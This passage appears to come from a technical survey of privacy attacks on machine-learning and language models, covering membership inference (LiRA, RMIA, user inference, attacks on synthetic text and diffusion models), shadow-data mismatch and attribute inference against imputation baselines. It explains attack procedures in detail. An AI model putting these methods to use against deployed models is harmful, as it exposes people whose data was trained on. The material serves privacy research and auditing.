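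Each training text also tends to leave a fainter trace in a large language model. The image classifiers in the LiRA experiments trained on the same pictures many times, whereas developers often train a large language model on each text only once. Training on millions of later texts can then overwrite that text's effect on the parameters.

Most attacks on large language models did not use shadow models. They used the model's loss on a text, or compared that loss with how well a standard compression program could shrink the text. In careful tests these attacks often did barely better than guessing, and some of the higher published scores came from flawed samples of texts that were and were not in the training data. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little about their training data.

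### Four thousand models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested the approach by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts, while earlier tests with strong attacks had used fewer than 100,000.

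In each experiment, the researchers trained every model on a random half of a pool of texts, then ran LiRA with a model's loss on the whole text as the score.

They first tested how many reference models the attack needed against a target model with 140 million parameters and about 7 million training texts. Going from 2 reference models to 16 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 16 to 128 raised it by another 7.6%. Going from 256 to 512 added only 0.2%. They used 128 for most experiments, half trained with the text being tested and half without it.

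LiRA also outperformed RMIA at this scale when the attacker could train enough reference models. With 64, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 and RMIA 0.658, but with four, RMIA was ahead by 0.643 to 0.594.

The table shows LiRA's results for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
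| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every AUC in the table is above 0.5 but below 0.7, and there is no steady trend with model size. Some of the variation may have other causes. In another experiment, the same 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass, 0.105 lower than in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute this difference to a different learning rate and chance variation between runs. It is about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst results in the table.

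Repeated passes over the training data made members easier to detect overall. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set and 0.744 after two passes over half the data, which takes the same amount of computation. For the 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. But at the very low false-positive rates needed for confident accusations, the attack found fewer members after the later passes than after the earlier ones.

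For a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million training texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large training sets. It was probably low for the small sets because one pass over 50,000 texts takes so few training steps that the model hardly learns anything.

### Which texts are exposed, and how reliably

The most exposed texts tended to be long. They also contained more distinctive words and more tokens outside the model's vocabulary, which fits Song and Shmatikov's finding that membership is easier to detect from a model's predictions on rare words. Members seen during most of the training run had, on average, about an even chance of being classified correctly. The chance was higher for texts seen near the end, because the model had less time to forget them.

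The model won't necessarily repeat a text that is easy to detect. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and most were around $10^{-44}$ or lower.

Of those 1,000 texts, 713 were members. Since half of the candidates were members, a score this high is about 2.5 times as common among members as among non-members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, about one in 41 of the texts above the same cut-off would be a member, so most of the attack's most confident verdicts would be wrong.

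The attack's verdict on a text can also depend on chance events in training. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on exactly the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random order. They attacked all of them with the same 128 reference models. If $q$ is the share of these targets for which the attack flags a text, two targets chosen at random disagree about it with probability

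$$\text{flip} = 2q(1-q).$$

This is 0 if the verdict never changes and 0.5 if the attack flags the text for half of the targets. Hayes and colleagues called a verdict a coin flip if a statistical test couldn't distinguish $q$ from one half, which here means the attack flagged the text for between 41% and 59% of the targets.

The AUC was nearly the same for every target, at $0.752 \pm 0.007$, but many individual verdicts changed from one target to another. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were coin flips. The figure was 39.8% when counting every text that the attack flagged for between 28% and 72% of the targets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the verdicts on about 15% of the members that the attack correctly identified were coin flips in this sense.

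The term "coin flip" can mislead, because a real coin would also flag half of the non-members. Here the threshold flagged only 2% of them, and just 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts. A flag is therefore some evidence of membership, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of non-membership, since the same text might well have been flagged after another training run. The strength of the evidence also depends on the text. Hayes and colleagues show one unstable member whose scores largely overlapped between models trained with and without it. A flag on a text like that is much weaker evidence than the average false-positive rate suggests.

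### Were the earlier attacks too weak?

Attacks without reference models had failed, which led Duan and colleagues to suggest in 2024 that the problem lay in the models rather than the attacks. According to SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, they pointed to single-pass training and the complicated distribution of the texts.

The large-scale experiments support part of each explanation. The earlier attacks were too weak, since LiRA clearly beat guessing on models trained in the ordinary way. But LiRA's attacker had 128 reference models, the target's architecture and data from the same source, and still couldn't reach an AUC of 0.7 on these models. An attacker with fewer resources is unlikely to do better with the same method.

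Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve in this setting. The bound applies to attacks that use the same information as LiRA, which reduces each text to one number, its total or average loss. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), Rossi, Aerni and colleagues showed that this discards useful evidence, because the losses on different tokens are related.

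Suppose a text has two tokens. Across the shadow models, the loss on each token has a standard deviation of 1, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.95. Training on the text lowers the first loss by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The sum of the losses then falls by 0.5, which is only a quarter of its standard deviation of almost 2. The difference between the losses also changes by 0.5, but this is about 1.6 times its standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker who looks only at the sum would miss most of the evidence.

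The adapted attack replaces LiRA's two normal curves with multivariate normal distributions over all the token losses. This requires estimating the variance of each token's loss and the covariance of every pair. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 of these values, too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen shadow models. Rossi and colleagues therefore used an estimator that pulls the results towards a simpler pattern, with equal variances and no correlation, and does so more strongly when there is little data. They also found it better to pool the models trained with and without the text when estimating the covariances, which doubles the number of examples.

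In one language-modelling test at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted attack found up to 87.5 times as many members as ordinary LiRA, with the same shadow models and almost no extra computation. Ordinary LiRA found hardly any, so a large multiple was easier to achieve. The language experiments used a small recurrent network trained from scratch and a larger model that was only fine-tuned, and some of the test texts were random tokens chosen because models memorise them easily. Attacks on ordinary texts in single-pass training might be able to exceed an AUC of 0.7, but these experiments don't test that.

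More access to the target model may also help. SAFR AI describes high-precision attacks on pretrained models by an attacker who can compute gradients and has a random sample of less than 0.001% of the real training set. Few outsiders would have gradient access or such a sample.

### One reference model instead of many

The user inference test by Kandpal and colleagues combines evidence from many of a person's texts, as the 2019 audit did, but doesn't use shadow models. It applies when a company has fine-tuned a pretrained model on users' data and the auditor can query both the fine-tuned and pretrained models. The pretrained model is the only reference the test needs, so the auditor doesn't have to train any models.

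For each text, the auditor compares the probability that the fine-tuned model $M$ gives it with the probability from the original model $B$. In a version that adjusts for the number of tokens $n_x$, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\log p_M(x) - \log p_B(x)}{n_x}.$$

The original model accounts for how predictable the text is in general, so the score measures how much fine-tuning improved the prediction. The auditor averages the scores over a person's texts. None of these texts has to be in the training set, because fine-tuning on some of a person's writing can improve predictions of the rest.

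Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, proposed a better way to combine the scores. A plain average can depend too heavily on one odd text. Their method uses people known not to have contributed, such as those who opened an account after the company trained the model:

1. Score the texts of one group of known non-participants.
2. For each text by the person in question, find the share $Q$ of the non-participants' texts that score at least as high, giving each non-participant equal weight.
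3. Convert this share to $-\log Q$, so that unusual scores count for more, but treat any share below 5% as 5%.
4. Average the results over the person's texts.
5. Compare the average with those of a second group of known non-participants.

The limit in step 3 stops one extreme text from deciding the outcome. Suppose one person has two texts that each score in the top 15%, while another has one text in the top 1% and one at the very bottom. The second person's average is higher without the limit (2.30 against 1.90), but the limit lowers it to 1.50 and leaves the first person's at 1.90.

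Step 5 adds the person being tested to the second group and computes a p-value, the share of that enlarged group ranking at least as high as the person. If the person didn't contribute and is otherwise comparable to the group, the chance of a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%. The 2019 audit learned its threshold from shadow models, and that threshold was often wrong for the target. This test addresses that weakness by basing the threshold on the target's behaviour on known non-members.

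Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, after fine-tuning it separately on each of four collections. They used at most 16 texts from each person or website, none of them from the training set. The last two columns of the table show the share of participants detected at a nominal false-positive rate of 10%.

| Collection | Participants | AUC, average | AUC, capped | Detected, average | Detected, capped |
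|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts | 84 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| News websites | 1,348 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 20.9% | 24.1% |
| Enron mailboxes | 70 | 0.807 | 0.831 | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Chromium developers | 50 | 0.618 | 0.635 | 17.9% | 21.8% |

The new method ranks participants slightly better in every collection. On the Enron emails, however, it detected fewer participants than the plain average did, partly because it had only 25 people for the second group and its actual false-positive rate was 7.8%.

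These results are too weak to support a complaint against a company. Outside the Enron emails, the test missed at least three quarters of participants even when allowed to wrongly flag one non-participant in ten. A stricter standard also requires many more known non-participants. With 59 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. To limit false accusations to one in a thousand, the auditor would need at least 999.

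### Two forecasts from 2019

Song and Shmatikov expected deeper models to leak more. This holds when the amount of training data stays the same. Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes on about 8.3 million texts each, with 16 repetitions, and the share of members found rose steadily with the number of parameters. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and in the experiments that did the same, the model with 1 billion parameters leaked less than the one with 85 million. All these experiments varied the total number of parameters rather than depth alone, so they test the prediction only approximately.

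The other forecast was that the audit would fail on models with a very large number of users. The evidence on single texts points the same way. The attack on the 140-million-parameter model got weaker as the training set grew from 1 million to 10 million texts, and Morris and colleagues had found a similar decline with a simpler attack. The tests of user inference had too few users to settle the question, but they show that the number of users isn't the only influence, because the Enron emails were much easier to detect than the comments of a similar number of Reddit users.

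A stronger audit might still work on a large model if the person has copies of the actual training texts. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC for one text was 0.678. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations between members and non-members. Averaging the scores of 16 independent texts, all of them in the training set, would widen the gap to 2.6 standard deviations and raise the AUC to about 0.97. The real figure would be lower because texts by one person aren't independent and people rarely know which of their texts a company used. Hayes and colleagues didn't group their texts by author. The calculation suggests that the forecast may depend more on how many reference models the auditor can train, and on access to the right texts, than on the number of users alone.

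### Attackers who see only generated text

Many services return text without probabilities, as in the translation experiment. An attacker can still prompt the model several times with the start of a text and measure how closely the continuations match the rest. Some attackers can't choose the prompts. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on private records, use it to write synthetic ones, and release only those, believing that this protects the originals.

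Shadow training can be adapted to synthetic data. The attacker fine-tunes some generators with a given record and some without it, has each produce a synthetic dataset, and learns how the record's presence changes those datasets. The same design works in principle for a generator of tables, such as synthetic patient records. PropInfer's word-frequency attack was similar, but it estimated a proportion rather than detecting whether one record was present.

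*The Canary's Echo* (2025), by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues, tested membership inference on synthetic text from fine-tuned language models. One attack fits a simple model of word sequences to the synthetic text and measures how probable the candidate text is under that model, using synthetic text from reference models for comparison. The attack did better than guessing, so releasing only synthetic text doesn't remove the risk.

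Meeus and colleagues measured the leak with canaries, artificial texts that a researcher plants in a training set. When the researcher has direct access to the model, the easiest canaries to detect are strange ones that the model can only have memorised. These canaries were poor tests of synthetic text, because a model asked for ordinary reviews or news stories seldom writes anything like them. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending left clearer traces in the synthetic text. An owner who tests synthetic data with the usual canaries could therefore overestimate its safety.

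### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate one token after another, but a masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. An attacker can't directly read a single probability for a whole text from the model, because its loss depends on which tokens are hidden.

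*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) uses this dependence as the signal for an attack. The attacker hides 5%, 20%, 35% or 50% of a text's tokens, choosing them at random eight times at each level, and records the average loss on the hidden tokens. A model that has memorised the text can restore them with low loss at every level. The attack combines these losses with other measurements, some from inside the model, for a total of 46 numbers per text.

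The targets were versions of a model with 600 million parameters, fine-tuned separately on six kinds of text such as scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning took six or seven minutes per target on one graphics card, so shadow models took little compute to train. Shailesh K trained three, used their known members and non-members to train an attack model, and applied it to the targets.

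The shadow-model attack had an average AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.878 for an attack model trained on known members and non-members of the target itself. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the shadow-model attack found 19.5% of members and the other attack found 27.4%. These percentages are rough because the test, as described, had only 300 non-members for each kind of text, and 1% of 300 is three texts. On computer code, the shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.755, lower than the 0.795 of an existing attack that uses no shadow models.

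The shadow models trained on a mixture of all six kinds of text in the test, though not on the same texts. The abstract nevertheless describes the shadow data as coming from unrelated domains. Because the attack model had already learned from examples of the target's kind of text, the result doesn't show that the attack works with unfamiliar kinds of text.

The conditions also favoured the attacker because each target made five passes over only 1,000 texts, which probably causes more memorisation than a single pass over millions. However, the attack may need less access than the full version uses. An attack model that used only eight numbers, measuring the losses and the uncertainty of the target's predictions, still had an AUC of 0.843. An attacker could compute these from the predicted probabilities for the hidden tokens, without seeing the target's inner layers.

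## What if the attacker's data or model does not match the target's?

In most of the tests so far, researchers split one dataset at random and gave part to the target's owner and part to the attacker. Few real attackers have such closely matched data. Someone attacking a hospital's model may hold records from another country, where patients and record-keeping differ. The attacker may also have too little data, or train shadow models with a different architecture or training recipe from the target's. Earlier results on mismatched data were mixed. The 2017 attack tolerated some noise in its shadow data, but the 2019 audit of a Reddit model became much less accurate when it used Wikipedia text and the model returned short lists of words.

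### One shadow model, borrowed data, or no shadow model

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) removed the assumptions of the 2017 attack one at a time. They first replaced its many shadow models with a single shadow model, and its separate attack models for each class with a single attack model. For each record, the attack model receives only the three largest probabilities in descending order, or both if there are only two classes.

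On CIFAR-100, this attack had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original design, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models. In tests on four datasets, adding shadow models, up to ten, made no significant difference. The attack only has to learn one general boundary between members and non-members, and a single shadow model provides thousands of examples to learn it from. LiRA needs many more shadow models because it estimates how models behave on each record.

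Salem and colleagues then dropped the requirement for matching data. In their "data transferring attack", the attacker trains the shadow model on a different dataset, which may be for a different kind of task. The attacker uses this model only to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members, not to imitate the target. The table compares some of the results with those for matched data. Google's cloud service trained both the target and the shadow model for the last two rows.

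| Target's data | Shadow data | Precision | Recall | Precision, matched | Recall, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Faces | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts | Purchases, 10 classes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | Locations | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Locations | Purchases, 100 classes | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

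Borrowed data didn't work for every pair of datasets. When Salem and colleagues compared their attacks, they reported the data transferring attack's best result for each target. A real attacker couldn't pick the best shadow dataset this way without already knowing some of the target's members.

Their last attack needs no shadow model. It flags a record as a member if the target's largest probability exceeds a threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know the record's true class. To set the threshold, the attacker queries the target with 1,000 random inputs, such as images of random pixels, and treats them as non-members. Setting the threshold so that 10% of these inputs exceeded it worked well on most datasets, and on several, the largest probability distinguished members from non-members with an AUC above 0.8. But random inputs aren't always a good substitute for real non-members. The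 method did poorly on purchases with 10 classes, and Salem and colleagues couldn't apply it to census records or newsgroup posts because it was unclear what range the random values should cover.

### Why the largest probabilities carry over

A classifier for 20 newsgroups returns 20 probabilities and one for CIFAR-100 returns 100, so an attack model built for one can't take the other's output as input. Keeping only the three highest probabilities gives every list the same length. Sorting them also removes the class names, so the attack model can't use facts about a particular class and can only learn from how strongly the classifier favours its top answer.

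Suppose the top three probabilities from an overfitted newsgroup model are typically (0.97, 0.01, 0.01) for a post it trained on and (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) for a new one. An overfitted photograph classifier might give (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) and (0.45, 0.15, 0.10). A cut-off of 0.8 for the largest probability separates members from non-members in both models. Salem and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the top three probabilities for CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts. Members and non-members formed tight clusters, and the same boundary separated them in both datasets. The attack didn't transfer between handwritten digits and purchases with 10 classes, and neither dataset showed such clusters.

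So the two models probably have to match in how they overfit, rather than in the subject of their data. The CIFAR-100 target classified only 22% of new pictures correctly, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on training pictures. On census records, where this gap was two points, even the attack with matched data had precision and recall of only about 0.5.

The attack loses little accuracy by ignoring the smaller probabilities. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, an attack model was 97.4% accurate with the top three probabilities, 97.5% with the whole sorted list and 95.3% with the unsorted list.

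### Why studies disagree about unmatched data

He and colleagues used the top-three attack to test whether shadow data has to match the target's. Against a target trained on CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy was 0.960 with shadow data from CIFAR-100 and 0.958 with photographs of 80 types of scene. They also collected about 550 pictures for each CIFAR-100 class from Naver, a South Korean search engine. Against one type of network, the attack's accuracy was 0.983 with these pictures and 0.982 with matched data. They concluded that the attacker doesn't need data from the target's distribution.

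Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, got a different result using CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. This lets researchers change the source of the pictures without changing the classes. They trained the target on the CIFAR part and gave the attacker only the ImageNet part, which weakened the attack in most cases. This mismatch seems milder than the one between photographs and newsgroup posts, so its size can't explain the disagreement. The targets, attacks and measures of success also differed.

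The models that He and colleagues attacked were much easier targets than Liu and colleagues' models. They classified every training picture correctly but only about a third of new CIFAR-100 pictures. Liu and colleagues trained their targets on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which reduces overfitting. Even with matched data, the top-three attack was right only 57.7% of the time against one of these targets, also trained on CIFAR-100. When members and non-members differ as much as they did in He and colleagues' tests, even a badly placed boundary can separate most of them.

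The attacks also used different information. Liu and colleagues try to reconstruct how the target's loss on a record changed during training. The attacker distils a copy of the target by training it on the target's outputs for auxiliary data, and saves the copy after each pass. The attack model's inputs are the record's losses on every saved copy and on the target. The attacker repeats the process with a shadow model to get labelled examples. If the auxiliary data is unsuitable, the shadow model behaves less like the target, and the saved copies show less accurately how the target's loss changed during training.

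Calibrated attacks such as LiRA and RMIA depend on the auxiliary data in a similar way. In its simplest form, calibration takes the target's score for a record and subtracts the average score from reference models:

$$S'(x) = S(x) - \overline{S}_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Here the score $S$ is the negative of the loss. Suppose a photograph of an aeroplane from an odd angle wasn't in the target's training set, and the target's loss on it is 1.5. The target trained on a few similar pictures, but the reference models trained on none and have an average loss of 6, so the calibrated score is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. A member with a loss of 0.01 on the target and 0.5 on the reference models scores only 0.49, so the attack ranks the non-member higher.

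He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, found errors of this kind even with reference data from the target's distribution. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, calibration gave some non-members with high losses a score above 7. One cause is that any sample over-represents some kinds of record and under-represents others. Data from a different source would probably have larger imbalances. They give the attack model both the original and the calibrated score, because a record with a very high loss on the target model is almost never a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attack found 5.1% of CIFAR-10 members, about 2.5 times as many as offline LiRA.

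### How much the measure of success explains

He and colleagues mainly reported accuracy, which is a poor guide to how many members an attack can identify with few false positives. When Liu and colleagues reduced the auxiliary data for distillation from 220,000 pictures to 20,000, the attack's accuracy fell only from 0.730 to 0.713, but the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 5.3% to 1.8%. This share didn't fall steadily at the sizes in between, and with 10,000 non-members this rate allows only ten false positives. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but accuracy alone would still have hidden most of the decline.

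The stricter measure wouldn't necessarily have shown the top-three attack getting worse under a mismatch, because the attack already performs poorly by that measure. On Liu and colleagues' four image datasets, it found between 0.0% and 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even with matched data, while guessing would find 0.1%. The attack transfers easily because it uses a crude signal, but that signal was almost useless for identifying members on these better-trained targets.

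### A different architecture or training recipe

Mismatched architectures weakened the attacks only modestly when the networks were related. In one of He and colleagues' tests against a 34-layer network, the attack's accuracy was 0.954 with a shadow model of the same type and 0.947 with an 18-layer version. Liu and colleagues found that their attack worked best with the target's architecture, about as well with a related one, and less well with an unrelated one.

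Salem and colleagues also changed the shadow model's training settings. With 100 shopping styles, matched settings gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86. Halving the batch size, hidden units and regularisation lowered precision to 0.86 and recall to 0.83, and doubling these settings lowered precision to 0.82 and recall to 0.80.

Attacks worked poorly when they used an entirely different kind of classifier from the target, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) against a neural network. Salem and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same shadow data, and gave the attack model labelled outputs from all three. When the target was a neural network or a logistic regression, this worked as well as knowing the target's type. Against a random forest, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 and recall from 1.0 to 0.93.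 Each target was of a type included in the mixture, so these tests don't show how well the attack works on other types.

### A language model trained by a teacher

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, measured the effect of unmatched data on current language models. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. The student writes an answer to a problem. The teacher sees the problem and a reference answer, and gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never sees the reference answer, which might contain a doctor's confidential notes.

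The attacker has a problem and its reference answer and wants to know whether they were in the training set. The attacker also knows the original student model, the teacher and the training settings, and can see the target's token probabilities. The attack has four steps:

1. Train eight reference models by the same method on auxiliary records, leaving out the candidates.
2. Give the target the problem and the reference answer, and have it write eight new answers.
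3. For each token in these answers, calculate the gap between the target's log-probability and the highest log-probability from any reference model, this time showing the models only the problem and the answer so far.
4. Average the gaps, counting positive ones in full and negative ones at 4% of their size.

If $p_T$ is the target's probability for a token and $p_k$ the probability from reference model $k$, the gap and its contribution to the score are

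$$d = \log p_T - \max_k \log p_k, \qquad s = \max(d, 0) - 0.04\,\max(-d, 0).$$

The score therefore rises substantially only when the target is more confident than all eight reference models. This happened for just 7% of tokens in one mathematics test, so an ordinary average of the losses revealed almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues trained five student models in each of three fields (mathematics, medicine and coding) and tested each on 512 members and 512 non-members. With matched auxiliary data, the attack had an average AUC of 0.875 and found 46.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

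The reference models had to go through the same kind of training as the target. In one mathematics test, using only the original student, before distillation, as the reference gave an AUC of 0.513, while using the average of the trained reference models on the same answers gave 0.853. On-policy distillation makes many answers more probable whether or not a particular problem was in the training set, and a comparison with the original student doesn't correct for this general change.

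Lu and colleagues tested unmatched data by training reference models on DeepMath-103K, a different collection of mathematics problems from the one used for the targets. The last two columns show the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Student | AUC, matched | AUC, DeepMath | Members found, matched | Members found, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.916 | 0.772 | 41.8% | 16.4% |
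| Qwen3-4B | 0.922 | 0.767 | 57.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.913 | 0.740 | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.925 | 0.884 | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.832 | 0.723 | 20.7% | 12.3% |

On average, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and the share of members found fell from 45% to 20%. The loss is larger on the stricter measure but obvious on both, so the choice of measure can explain only part of the disagreement between the image studies. A precise attack can become much less effective even when the unmatched data covers the same subject, though here it still did much better than guessing.

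### Auxiliary records written by a language model

An attacker without suitable records can generate them with a language model. Lu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to write new problems and reference answers based on the candidate records, without indicating which candidates were members. They then trained reference models on these and attacked the Qwen3-1.7B students. With real auxiliary data, the attack's AUC was 0.916 in mathematics, 0.966 in medicine and 0.847 in coding. With the generated records, it remained effective in mathematics and medicine but was weaker in coding. Lu and colleagues suggest that coding records are harder to imitate because both the problem's requirements and the program's structure have to match.

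This attacker started with an unusually good set of examples. The mathematics targets had trained on only 512 problems, all of which were among the 1,024 candidates that the language model used as examples. Someone who wants to test a single record would have much less to imitate. But the candidates included only about 3% of the training set in medicine, where the attack worked, and 6% in coding, where it worked less well, so coverage of the training set can't explain why the attack worked better in medicine than in coding.

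Generated records can also replace shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) estimates how confident the target would be about a picture if it hadn't trained on it, by querying the target with similar pictures. These "neighbours" come from a held-out test set or from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can produce variations of a given picture. The attack then follows offline LiRA, using the target's scores on the neighbours in place of shadow models' scores on the original. Because all the scores come from the target, the attacker doesn't have to match its architecture or training recipe.

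The neighbours have to be similar to the original, but not too similar. If the target memorised a picture, it may also be unusually confident about a near-copy, which hides the signal. Rita and colleagues report that their attacks came much closer to the performance of shadow-model attacks than an earlier method that also trains no extra models did. However, they gave the test pictures wrong labels to increase memorisation, and for the generated neighbours they reported the best result over 36 combinations of settings. An attacker who didn't know any members of the training set couldn't tell which combination was best.

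### What a failed attack tells the owner

If an attacker fails to identify members because their data doesn't match the target's, that reveals little about how much the model leaks. An owner who tested the Qwen3.5-2B mathematics student with DeepMath would conclude that an attacker could find 13.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but an attacker with matched data could find 47.7%. Other attackers may later obtain or generate better data, and the owner can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

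Owners can avoid this mistake because, unlike an outside attacker, they know the architecture and training settings and can set aside part of their own data to train matched reference models. If the attack still fails, missing data isn't the reason. Lu and colleagues ran such a test on student models trained with differential privacy, using reference models trained the same way. The attack's AUC was between 0.490 and 0.510, about the same as guessing. Differential privacy also removed most of the benefit of training. The student's score on a competition mathematics exam rose by 1.7 percentage points instead of 5.0, and the gain in medicine almost disappeared.

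Even when an attack with matched data fails, private data may leak in other ways. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) examines methods that compress a private dataset into a small set of synthetic images and train a model on those. With some of these methods, membership inference rarely succeeded, yet the synthetic images looked almost exactly like the private ones.

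## How can one tell whether an attack has read the model or only the data?

Poorly matched data can make an attack fail against a model that leaks. An attack can also succeed without learning anything from the target model. Shadow data alone may be enough to predict a sensitive attribute, and members may differ from non-members in ways that are noticeable without querying the model. One can check for this by measuring how well an attacker would do without the model.

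### Guessing an attribute from the rest of the record

Suppose an attacker wants to know which patients in a hospital's training set smoke. The attacker knows each patient's age, job and diagnosis, and has similar records from other hospitals that say who smokes. A classifier trained on those records correctly classifies 70% of the patients. When the attacker also uses the hospital's model, accuracy rises to 72%. If half of the patients smoke, a paper could report 72% accuracy against 50% for guessing, but the model contributed only two of those 22 points.

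Statisticians call it imputation when they fill in a missing value from the rest of a record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, used it as the baseline for attribute inference. If $v$ stands for the known features and $t$ for the unknown attribute, imputation chooses the value of $t$ with the highest probability $\Pr[t \mid v]$. An attribute inference attacker can also query the target. The attacker enters each possible value of $t$ in turn and notes the probability $f_y(v,t)$ that the model gives to the record's true class $y$. The best black-box attack they tested combines the two and chooses

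$$\arg\max_t\ \Pr[t \mid v]\cdot f_y(v,t).$$

They compared the methods on 925,128 hospital stays in Texas and 1,676,013 American census records from 2019. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Data | Attribute | Most common value | Imputation | Imputation and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Gender | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Census | Race | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Hospital stays | Gender | 62% | 66% | 68% |
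| Hospital stays | Ethnicity | 72% | 72% | 74% |

In three of the four tests, three simpler attacks on the model did no better than always guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans describe the results in the last two columns as similar, which is fair for three of the rows, but for gender in the census records the model added five points.

### When the model adds something

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack works on the people most at risk, who often have a less common value of the attribute. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 partial records from the training set and asked for the 100 most likely to belong to Hispanic patients (28% of the hospital records) or Asian people (6% of the census records). They also varied how many complete records the attacker could learn from.

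They designed a white-box attack for this task. The attacker takes the complete records, changes the ethnicity in all of them to Hispanic, and runs them through the target model. Some neurons still respond more strongly to the records originally labeled Hispanic. The attacker finds the ten neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with that original label and uses a weighted average of their activations to score new records. The table gives the precision of each method. The combined attacks multiply their score by the probability from imputation.

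| Data | Attacker's records | Imputation | Black-box | Black-box, combined | White-box | White-box, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Hospital stays | 500 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Hospital stays | 50 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Census | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Census | 500 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
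| Census | 50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The black-box attack by itself was no better than picking records at random. The white-box attack was no better than imputation for an attacker with 5,000 records, but much better for an attacker with few. Part of its advantage on the census data may come from a poor baseline, since imputation should not get worse when the attacker has 500 records instead of 50. Access to the model also helped a little when the attacker's data was plentiful but skewed. With 5,000 records from the hospitals with the fewest patients, imputation had a precision of 0.44 and the white-box attack 0.49.

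Even a well-informed attacker could learn something from the model about a few people. In one run, the white-box attack gave scores above 0.9 to 76 hospital records that imputation rated as unlikely to belong to Hispanic patients, and 41 of those records did belong to Hispanic patients.

The information these attacks extracted from the model was mostly about the population. When Jayaraman and Evans retrained the model without the 39 most exposed hospital records, about 23 of them were still exposed. Differentially private training with $\varepsilon = 1$ didn't weaken the white-box attack either.

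### Attacks on representations

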